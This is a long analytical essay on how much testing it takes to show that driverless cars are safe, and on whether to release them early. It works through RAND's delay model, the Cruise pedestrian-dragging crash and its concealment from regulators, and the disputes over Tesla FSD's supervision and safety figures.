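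Of 1,000 car designs that fit this description, on average 900 would be 100 times as safe as human drivers, and 100 would be just below the human standard. If each design drove 69 million miles, about 893 of the safe designs and 47 of the unsafe ones would have no deaths. Of those 940 designs, 95% would be safe, so the company would have the confidence it wanted after a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles.

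For a test without deaths, the calculation reduces to

*n* = ln[19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (*p* − ε)

where θ is the engineers' initial confidence, *p* is the human death rate and ε is the company's goal. The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5. If θ is only 10%, the car needs 476 million miles. If it is 50%, the answer is 273 million, almost the same as RAND's.

The saving therefore depends almost entirely on whether engineers can justify the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving the car a simple backup system that can bring it to a safe stop. Engineers can check this system by conventional methods because it doesn't rely on machine learning. It could justify some confidence, but a backup that stops the car when a fault is detected may not help if the car fails to recognize a closed lane. Past success would be weak support, because by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 90% confidence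 would require eight consecutive earlier designs to have met the goal. Confirming that a single design was 100 times as safe as human drivers would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

The method also requires much more driving after a death. Even with 90% initial confidence, it requires 3.9 billion miles to show a rate below one death in 243 million miles after one death has occurred. A Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely at the start requires 1.15 billion. With these initial statements, no amount of driving can support a claim that the car is safer than the company's goal.

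Zhao and colleagues also partly answer Chambers's objection about updates. Suppose a car has completed its 69 million miles, and the company then changes the software or moves to another city. If engineers are certain that the change did not make the car more dangerous, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if they are 80% sure, another 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the 90% confidence applied only to the original car in the original city.

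### Simulating the dangerous moments

Developers can accumulate miles quickly in simulation. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, according to Zhao and colleagues, which is more than the 8.8 billion in RAND's calculation. But most miles, simulated or real, are uneventful, and a simulator can save much more time by skipping them.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once in a million miles, and the driverless car crashes in one of every 1,000 such encounters. The car would then crash this way once in a billion miles on the road. A simulator can stage just the encounters, so it produces a crash about once every 1,000 runs. Engineers then multiply the crash rate per encounter by the real frequency of encounters to get the rate per mile. They could estimate that rate to within 20% from about 96,000 runs instead of 96 billion miles of driving. Feng and colleagues (2023)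 developed a version of this approach for driverless cars that simulates dangerous scenes more often than they occur on the road, then corrects the results for the difference.

The result is accurate only if the assumed frequencies are. If dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common as engineers believe, the true crash rate from them is ten times the estimate. The list of scenes also has to be complete, because a type of scene that engineers leave out adds nothing to the estimated risk, even if many cars crash in it on the road. If engineers had never put a flooded road or a half-closed freeway lane into the simulator, billions of simulated miles would not have shown how Waymo's cars behaved there.

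The simulated cameras, tires and drivers must also behave like real ones. Engineers can check this by recreating real encounters and comparing the outcomes, but they need many encounters to show that errors are rare. Suppose the simulator correctly predicts whether a crash occurs in all of 300 randomly chosen encounters. By the shortcut, it could still be wrong in up to one encounter in 100. If it predicts a crash in one encounter in 1,000, and all its errors are missed crashes, the true crash rate could be 11 times the predicted one. To lower the possible error rate to one in 10,000, the simulator would have to predict about 30,000 real encounters without a mistake.

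Butler and Finelli described the same limit for statistical models of software. Experiments can disprove a model, but they cannot confirm its predictions about failures too rare to observe. A simulator can therefore help engineers find and correct dangerous behavior, but a low simulated death rate is much weaker evidence that the system is safe.

Accelerated testing of hardware has a related weakness. Engineers may run a part under high heat or vibration for a short time and infer how long it would last in normal use. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* explains that this inference assumes the part has one dominant way of failing and that the added stress speeds it up. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no equivalent stress, because it fails when a particular combination of events occurs.

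### Near misses and other stand-ins

Engineers can also count near misses, which are more common than crashes. If cars have 1,000 near misses for every crash, a test can measure the near-miss rate in a thousandth of the distance needed to measure the crash rate. Similarly, engineers can use crashes to estimate deaths. In the Insurance Institute's study, about one in 184 police-reported crashes of human drivers was fatal. If the same share of Waymo's police-reported crashes were fatal, its cars would have about 0.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

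The ratio of near misses to crashes may be quite different for a machine. A human who notices danger late often brakes just in time, which produces a near miss. A car that doesn't detect a pedestrian won't brake, so it may have very few near misses but hit the pedestrian at full speed. A company can use near misses to measure safety only if its own car has had enough crashes to check the ratio, and a very safe car won't have had enough.

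For similar reasons, takeovers by test drivers are a poor stand-in. Jäger and colleagues found that in Waymo's San Francisco test cars, takeovers caused by software problems became much rarer after about six months, but those caused by perception problems did not. The standard growth curve fitted the software data too poorly to support a forecast. Zhao and colleagues argue that companies can use such trends to plan their testing but should not base safety claims on them.

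Engineers use extreme value theory to try to get more information from each near miss. They measure how close each one came to a crash, for instance by the time left before impact. They then fit a curve to the closest calls and extend it to zero, where the cars would collide.

Suppose a test car comes within one second of a collision once in 1,000 miles, within 0.9 seconds once in 2,000 miles, and within 0.8 seconds once in 4,000 miles. If the rate keeps halving with each further tenth of a second, the car will crash about once in a million miles. If the rate had instead fallen to a third with every tenth, starting from the first, the estimate would be about one crash in 59 million miles. A modest change in how quickly the rate falls therefore changes the estimate by a factor of 58. NIST warns that two standard statistical models can fit a small set of failure data equally well and still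 predict failure rates that differ by orders of magnitude far outside the range of that data.

The method suits errors that worsen gradually, such as leaving too small a gap when changing lanes. It is less suitable for a perception system that works perfectly until it misses a person completely. Littlewood and Strigini argue more generally that a small change in a digital system's input can produce a completely different output, so engineers cannot assume that behavior changes smoothly.

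### Multiplying the failure rates of backups

The fastest way to calculate a very low failure rate is to multiply the failure rates of independent systems. In the earlier example, a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, so together they would miss one in 100 million if their failures are independent. A company could test each sensor with 30,000 encounters, whereas testing the pair directly would take 300 million.

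Butler and Finelli analyze an example with three versions of a program, written by separate teams. Each version makes an error in one of every million calculations, and the system does 3,600 calculations an hour. Since the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two versions err together. If their errors are independent, the failure rate is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 = 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

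or one failure in 93 million hours. The next table shows what happens if a small share of each version's errors has a common cause that makes all three fail together.

| Share of errors common to all three versions | Average time between system failures |
|---|---|
| None | 93 million hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 million hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 277,000 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 28,000 hours |

If one error in 1,000 has a common cause, the system fails more than 300 times as often as the multiplication predicts. Nearly all system failures then come from common causes, so the individual failure rates hardly matter.

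Testing the versions separately would not reveal whether they tend to fail together, and testing them together could take too long. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in several billion hours, but they actually do so once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would still probably have no joint failures, and the company could wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

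Experiments with less reliable programs suggest that the assumption of independent failures is often false. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on a random tenth of those but never on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, and both fail on a hundredth of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000 overall. That is 100 times the one-in-a-million rate found by multiplying the two versions' failure rates. For a driverless car, a pedestrian in dark clothes in heavy rain may be a hard input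 for every sensor.

Separate versions still help, and in that example the pair fails a tenth as often as either version alone. But to claim a larger improvement, a company has to measure how often its systems fail together, and for very rare failures that again requires more testing than it can do before release.

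## What does waiting cost, and what does early release cost?

If no test can show before release that a car meets a very strict standard, a regulator who insists on that standard will keep the car off the road for a long time. Meanwhile, people will die in crashes that it might have prevented. Releasing the car too early can also lead to deaths, through the crashes it causes and a public backlash that delays better cars.

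### "The Enemy of Good"

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study, is the best-known estimate of the harm from delaying release. It compares letting consumers use driverless cars once the cars are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the model behind the estimates. The user sets how quickly people adopt driverless cars, how safe the cars are at first and later, and whether cars already on the road can receive improvements. The user also sets traffic growth, the safety of ordinary cars and any extra travel that driverless cars encourage. The model does not predict these inputs but uses them to calculate yearly deaths with and without driverless cars.

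The researchers ran the model for 500 possible futures, and Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the results. In the short term, the 10% rule saved more lives than the stricter rules in nearly all the futures. In the long term, it saved more lives in every future, often over half a million more.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through one pair of futures.

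| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than average drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars are nearly perfect (about 90% better) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year they drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

By 2040, self-driving cars are about equally safe whether they are released early or late. Early release saves 520,000 more lives mainly because people have 20 more years to start using the cars. Wide use also helps the cars improve, so they become nearly perfect five years sooner.

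The result therefore depends on how long a stricter rule would delay release. If cars improved quickly in small fleets, a company might meet the 90% rule only a few years after the 10% rule, and waiting would cause far fewer deaths. The researchers considered such rapid improvement implausible, but it now looks less implausible. In the Insurance Institute's study, Waymo came close to the 75% rule after only about 50 million driverless miles, with 68% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers. However, Waymo was already carrying the public by then, so its record doesn't show that a company could get as far before any release. Deaths also may not have fallen by the same percentage as crashes.

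The 10% rule succeeded in all 500 futures, so the result holds under many different assumptions. But the researchers chose the range of those assumptions, and the model's inputs do not include a public backlash. Kalra acknowledged that the public reaction to a crash could halt the industry, even if the car was relatively safe. She thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics company, and had worked on Google's driverless cars. It said neither he nor the companies had influenced the study.

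### A small model of delay

A simpler calculation shows how much learning and backlash matter. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die on the roads if humans did all the driving, and machines take over 10% of the miles. If those miles are typical, 4,000 of the deaths would have happened on them. Machines that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 400 lives a year, and machines that are 90% safer would save 3,600.

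Suppose also that the better machine will be ready in five years. Releasing the 10% safer machine now saves 2,000 lives before then. But if an early crash provokes a backlash that delays the better machine by one year, 3,200 more people die that year than would have died with the better machine. Early release then saves 1,200 fewer lives than waiting. A delay of seven and a half months would cancel the benefit.

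Learning has the opposite effect. If experience with the weaker machine makes the better one available a year sooner, early release saves 400 lives in each of the first four years and 3,600 in the fifth, or 5,200 in total.

| What happens after early release | Lives saved compared with waiting |
|---|---|
| The better machine arrives on time | 2,000 |
| Backlash delays it by one year | −1,200 |
| Learning brings it forward by one year | 5,200 |
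| The early machine turns out 10% more dangerous than people, and the better one arrives on time | −2,000 |
| The early machine turns out 10% more dangerous than people, but the better one arrives a year sooner | 2,000 |

The last row is the most uncomfortable because it implies that releasing a driving system that kills more people than human drivers do can still save lives overall, if it speeds up the arrival of a much better one.

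These figures assume that machines drive 10% of miles from the first day, but real fleets start much smaller. If the early machine drove 1% of miles, it would save 200 lives in five years. If the better machine would drive 10% of miles, delaying it by three weeks would cancel that gain. A small early fleet therefore affects the number of deaths mostly by changing when the better machine arrives.

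### The argument for early release

Brad Templeton makes a bold version of the argument in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, an essay on his blog, Brad Ideas. He imagines a test car that kills someone every million miles, about 80 times the human rate. In 100 million miles it would kill 100 people. A mature fleet that drove a trillion miles a year, with one death per 500 million miles, would kill 2,000 people a year where human drivers would have killed 12,500. Getting that fleet a year sooner would save 10,500 lives. If only the number of deaths matters, bringing the mature fleet forward by four days would justify the 100 test deaths.

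Templeton instead favors "aggressive development with reasonable prudence", in which developers use test tracks and simulators whenever they can learn as quickly there as on roads, and avoid needless risks.

Supporters of early release usually assume that the machine is already safer than the people it replaces. Test driving before release can support this assumption for minor crashes but not for deaths. Koopman warned in the mailing-list discussion quoted earlier that companies also have an incentive to cherry-pick. Koopman and Widen point to a 2018 death during testing, which came much sooner than human death rates would have suggested. That car belonged to Uber and had a safety driver. The assumption is therefore much better supported for a company with a long public record than for a newcomer.

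Another premise is that driverless cars improve with use. When one makes a mistake, engineers can correct the software in every car, sometimes within days or weeks, whereas other drivers learn almost nothing from a human driver's crash. But a company can learn a great deal while a safety driver is still in the car. Templeton himself thinks that safety drivers probably speed up development, because they gather data on the car's mistakes. So the need to learn is a good reason to drive on public roads but a weaker reason to remove the safety driver.

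Shared software also spreads new mistakes. Koopman and Widen warn that one defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could withdraw it. More driving improves the software only if engineers notice problems and find repairs that work, as Waymo's repeated construction-zone incidents show.

The argument also assumes that people will adopt the machine, and that a later start means later adoption. In Templeton's example, driverless cars start at 0.25% of their eventual market and double their share every year, so they fill the market in nine or ten years. Starting a year later would delay full adoption, when the cars would be saving the most lives, by about a year. RAND's two scenarios allow for some catching up, since the nearly perfect cars take 30 years to reach 80% of miles driven, while the cars released earlier take 40 years.

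Adoption might be slower than either example assumes, because surveys suggest many people would refuse a car that is only slightly safer than they are. People who do adopt it may travel more. If everyone switched to a car that is 10% safer per mile and then traveled 15% farther, deaths would rise by 3.5%.

The public's reaction to a crash is also hard to predict. Uber had to shut down its testing after the 2018 death. When Templeton wrote, several people had died while using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, but he saw no slowdown in the company's sales.

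The premise with the most moral force is that people are harmed while release is delayed. Templeton argues that people normally have to justify taking a risk, but here they should also have to justify caution. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) objects that driverless cars are not the only way to save these people. If a car must hit either a cyclist or an oncoming vehicle, the city could have prevented the dilemma by putting the cyclist in a protected lane that no car can enter.

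A city can do both, and if it never builds the lane, the cyclist's death is still a result of delay. But the objection is partly right, because safer streets would reduce the number of deaths that result from delay. If they cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 20,000, the 90% safer machine in the small model would save 1,800 lives a year instead of 3,600.

### Consent and the drug-trial comparison

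Some people object to early release even if it would save lives overall, because robotaxis endanger pedestrians, who, unlike passengers, haven't chosen to take the risk. Templeton accepts that this makes cars different from drugs, which don't kill people who never take them.

One reply is that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either. Society lets teenagers drive, although they are among the most dangerous drivers, partly because they cannot become safe adult drivers without practice. If a robotaxi is less likely to hit a pedestrian than the driver it replaces, the pedestrian benefits from its release. This reply is good for a car that is already safer for pedestrians, but much weaker for one that is more dangerous at first, because the company is then raising one person's risk to benefit others.

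People have drawn opposite conclusions from the drug comparison. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a December 2025 post on the blog Schneier on Security, quotes a co-author of the forthcoming book *Driving Intelligence*, who argues that a company testing a cancer drug could not excuse deaths in the trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. The post also quotes a neurosurgeon, who notes that researchers stop a trial early if the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. He thinks driverless cars have reached that point and should expand quickly.

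Several readers of the post replied to the book's co-author that drug trials do compare death rates. Researchers worry when more patients die with the drug than without it, but they don't expect it to prevent every death. The readers are right that one death is not enough reason to reject a treatment. But drug trials also have volunteers who accepted the risk and, usually, a randomly chosen control group. A robotaxi launch has neither, and the company often chooses which human drivers to compare its cars with. The analogy therefore supports a release in which the company fixes that comparison in advance and reports every serious injury to an outside body that can stop the release.

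Another objection is that the people harmed may not be the people saved. In Goodall's example, a car saves passengers but kills more pedestrians. Early release can also expose today's road users to more danger so that future ones will be safer, which Koopman and Widen call ethically controversial. They add that the future benefit needs discounting, partly because it may never arrive. Templeton agrees that the deaths along the way will have achieved nothing if nobody ever builds a car safer than human drivers.

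Defenders of early release can reply that many of the people saved later will also be pedestrians and cyclists. Public health officials likewise recommend vaccines that seriously harm a few people, because the vaccines save many more. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) responds that counting only the total number of lives saved assumes a purely utilitarian view. It adds that the cars can't deliver their benefit until the public trusts them, and that the public will trust them only if they behave acceptably.

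A small, temporary increase in risk might be defensible if the later benefit were large and likely. But the company should first have to show that it couldn't learn the same things with a safety driver in the car.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, is a clear example of a release that went wrong. By August 2023, California had allowed it to carry paying passengers in San Francisco without drivers, although its cars had already blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews. A week after the latest approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and its passenger was injured. Regulators then told Cruise to halve its fleet, according to a news report cited in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024).

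On the night of October 2, a woman was crossing a street against the signal and stopped in the crosswalk because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

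*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs these events from two reports commissioned by Cruise, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. The car's software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map hid this. The woman's legs made a wheel slip, and the car stopped only because it detected the slipping. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the car had a functional insufficiency, like those behind Waymo's June recall.

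Exponent's data suggest that Cruise's car could have avoided the woman completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, although Cruise wrote that the car had "unavoidably struck her". She entered the lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. A few seconds earlier, the car had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was walking across its lane. It had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

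### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to the Quinn Emanuel report. Staff met city, state and federal officials that day and played, or tried to play, a video that showed it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging.

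California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage shown to the department ended when the car first stopped. The department learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although NHTSA required a description of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video that day but left the dragging out of its next report. It filed a corrected version the following month, according to Products Liability Law Reporter.

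On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test without drivers. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023), but it soon stopped all driving nationwide. In November it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reports. Its chief executive and many other leaders left, and it cut 24% of its workforce. It also paid the injured woman more than $8 million.

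NHTSA later imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise and required it to report its mileage, its traffic violations and any software updates likely to affect its driving. In November 2024 Cruise admitted a federal criminal charge of providing a false record to influence an investigation. Its agreement with prosecutors required a $500,000 fine and let them revive the charge if Cruise broke the terms within three years, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Quinn Emanuel had earlier found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, but the later admission carries more weight because Cruise had hired the firm.

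In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business. GM (2024) cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and did not mention the crash. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, according to *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024), and Cruise had lost $3.48 billion in 2023.

### Released too early, or hidden?

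The Cruise case shows the downsides of both waiting and early release. The dragging is good evidence that Cruise had removed its drivers too soon. The woman ended up in front of the car in a very unusual way, but the flaw was more general, because the car could hit a person, lose track of them and drive on. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for approval from remote staff before moving again. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, so a short wait might have prevented the dragging. Cruise could have recognized the need for that rule and adopted it before release, without any driving on public roads.

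One crash cannot show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous on average than human drivers, and a human driver caused the first collision. The DMV suspended the permits, without comparing crash rates, because of what the car did after the crash and because Cruise failed to disclose it.

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and Cruise might have kept its permits if it had been honest, since regulators had only halved its fleet after the fire-truck crash. But the DMV treated the car's unsafe behavior as a separate reason, so Cruise could have lost its permits even if it had disclosed everything. It is even less certain that the suspension led to Cruise's closure. General Motors had financial reasons to leave the business anyway, although losing the permits while Waymo kept operating can only have made Cruise's position worse.

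Concealment also weakens the claim that early release makes machines safer, because regulators and rival companies cannot learn from failures they don't know about. Cruise corrected its software within about a month, but by then the DMV had heard about the dragging from someone else.

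## Does a human supervisor justify a lower threshold?

The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian had no human driver. A company that sells driver assistance keeps a human at the wheel, so it can argue that a higher failure rate is acceptable for its software than for an automated driving system, because the driver will catch most of the software's mistakes.

Tesla argues this way in Europe, where it wants EU-wide approval for the driver assistance it has long sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD). The system steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions while the driver watches. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dossier for regulators, treats the software as one of several layers of protection, which also include an attentive driver, a system that checks the driver's attention, and education about what the car can't do.

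A human supervisor can justify a lower threshold for the software, because a pedestrian is equally safe whether the software or the driver brakes in time. But this argument makes the driver part of the safety system, so the company needs evidence about the driver's reliability as well as the software's.

### How reliable is the pair?

A failure leads to danger only if the system makes it and the driver then misses it:

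uncaught failures per mile = system failures per mile × chance that the driver misses a failure

The same formula applies to a person who approves an AI agent's actions. It is awkward to apply because the share of failures a person catches can depend on how often the system fails. Drivers who rarely see a failure may stop looking for one. The catch rates in this table are invented, and the second column assumes 12,000 miles of driving a year.

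| System fails once per | Failures the driver sees | Share the driver catches | Uncaught failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 12 a year | 99.9% | 1 |
| 10,000 miles | about 1 a year | 98% | 2 |
| 100,000 miles | 1 in 8 years | 70% | 3 |
| 1 million miles | 1 in 83 years | 0% | 1 |

The system in the second row is ten times as reliable as the one in the first, but the software and driver together are half as safe. A tenfold improvement in the software helps only if the driver's chance of missing a failure grows less than tenfold, and here it grows twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%. In the last row the driver adds no protection, and the pair is exactly as safe as in the first. The danger is at intermediate reliability, where the software works well enough that drivers stop paying attention but fails too often to run without them.

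Even an attentive supervisor can't catch every failure. If one failure in 100 happens too fast for anyone to react, a perfectly alert driver of the second car would still miss one failure per million miles. The driver and the software can also fail from a common cause. For example, thick fog may hide a stopped truck from both.

### Why people stop watching

Industrial engineers faced this problem long before carmakers did. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand, rather than eliminate, the problems with its human operators. The operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions but gets less practice at handling them, and must act quickly on very little information when something goes wrong. By contrast, workers who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process.

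Colyer (2020), in *Ironies of automation*, applies Bainbridge's paper to self-driving cars and quotes its claim that even a highly motivated person cannot stay effective for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which very little happens. The driver of a car that fails once in 10,000 miles would, at 40 mph, have to watch for an average of 250 hours between failures. Strauch (2017), a retired accident investigator, reviewed developments since Bainbridge's paper and concluded that the issues it raised remained unresolved despite a great deal of research.

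The half-hour limit goes back to Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Those percentages don't apply to driving, because a driver has more to look at than a pointer, but they show how soon attention can decline.

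Drivers are also slow to take back control. In a 2017 simulator experiment, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to resume driving at 70 mph when nothing urgent was happening. The quickest response took about two seconds and the slowest about 26. A car at 70 mph travels about half a mile in 26 seconds. People would respond faster in an emergency, but they might also steer worse.

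Google saw the effect on real roads in 2012, when it lent highway-driving prototypes to employees who had promised to watch the road and knew that cameras were filming them. One employee turned around to search the back seat at 65 mph. Google dropped supervised highway driving, and the project, which later became Waymo, set out to build cars that need no supervisor.

### What the Autopilot crashes showed

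The largest body of evidence on real drivers comes from crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarizes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

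For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

At 65 mph, a car travels nearly 500 feet in five seconds. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents for which NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had passed the checks Tesla then used to make sure they were engaged.

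The sample includes only crashes and leaves out every driver who braked in time, so it can't be used to calculate what share of Autopilot's failures drivers catch. It does show that inattention was the main reason these drivers failed to intervene, since very few of the hazards appeared too suddenly for an alert person to react.

The review also found a type of failure that the formula leaves out. In 55 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering without realizing it, usually by nudging the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on, so nobody was steering. Forty-three of these cars crashed within five seconds. This failure happens in the handover between driver and car, so it could not happen to a human driving alone or to a fully automated car.

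NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with software that would operate in many situations. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot, about two million, to add stronger controls and warnings. Four months later, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. One part of the remedy, a simpler way of switching Autopilot on, was not the default setting, and NHTSA found that drivers could change that setting even while driving. Reuters (2026) reported that the inquiry was still active in May 2026.

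### Tesla's newer system

FSD attempts far more than Autopilot did, so its driver has more kinds of mistake to watch for. In 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, into cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. It lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, among about 2.9 million cars. Some of the cars seem to have stopped at a red light and then driven into the junction anyway.

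The agency is asking whether drivers had enough warning or time to prevent these errors. The case for a lower threshold depends largely on the answer. A driver waiting at a red light has no reason to expect the car to set off, and may need a second or two to understand what is happening. If the car has already entered the junction by then, the driver's attention hasn't prevented the error.

A second investigation concerns glare, fog and dust. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla built a system to detect when they can't see well and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either failed to detect that the cameras' vision was impaired or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine.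 In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more fatal crashes in which federal records list Tesla's Autopilot or FSD as engaged (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). A month earlier, a Tesla drove through a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on, but nobody had confirmed that the system was active. If he was right, the software, the driver and the monitoring system all failed at once.

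None of this gives a crash rate. Tesla owners drive billions of miles with FSD, so it could make driving safer even with a few dozen bad crashes.

### The dispute over Tesla's figures

On its safety page, Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, according to Electrek. That would make driving with FSD eight times as safe. The FSD figure is based on 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, so chance explains little of the gap, and the dispute is about what Tesla compares.

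Tesla's executives had earlier claimed that its cars were ten times safer. Reuters found that the company had counted its own cars' crashes only when an airbag went off, but had counted other cars' crashes whenever a vehicle was towed, which happens in many milder crashes. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups, the advantage fell to about three times.

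Benedetti doesn't believe the figure of three either. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8, which skews the comparison. Owners also use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. And Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver took over to correct an FSD mistake and crashed eight seconds later, Tesla would not count the crash against FSD.

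In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman called Tesla's November 2025 report marketing puffery. Outsiders can't easily produce a better one, because federal rules don't require companies to report how far their cars drive. In a June letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators complained about this gap and about Tesla's practice of blacking out crash details in the public records.

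The dossier for European regulators contains a much better comparison, between FSD and Teslas that people drove themselves with features such as automatic emergency braking switched on. This removes most of the difference in the cars' age and equipment. In North America, Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD, depending on the type of road, but acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. If people switch FSD off when a junction looks difficult, those harder miles count as manual driving.

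The European figures show how much such choices matter. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that from April to August 2026, FSD had 12 collisions in 102.1 million kilometers, while manually driven Teslas had 627 in 1,295.7 million. Tesla presents this as 4.1 times fewer crashes. But FSD did 64% of its driving on highways, compared with 45% for the manual cars. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as the manual cars, with its crash rate on each type of road unchanged, the figure would have been 3.1. Chance is another source of uncertainty, because with only 12 FSD collisions, the true value of Tesla's 4.1 could be anywhere from about two to eight.

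An advantage of that size would still be impressive if it were real, but it fits poorly with research on simpler systems. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, a policy letter, cites IIHS research that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. FSD may be better than those systems. Most likely, an attentive person using FSD crashes somewhat less often than the same person driving without it, but nobody outside Tesla can determine how much less often.

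### Why the record doesn't transfer to driverless cars

Even perfect figures of this kind would measure the driver and the system together. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles. Even assuming for simplicity that each came from a failure the driver missed, we would also need to know how many failures drivers caught to calculate the system's own failure rate.

| Share of failures drivers caught | Miles between major collisions without a driver |
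|---|---|
| None | 5.3 million |
| 90% | 530,000 |
| 99% | 53,000 |
| 99.9% | 5,300 |

The same record could come from a system that could safely drive alone or from one that would crash a thousand times as often. At 90%, the unsupervised car would already do worse than the average driver, by Tesla's own figure.

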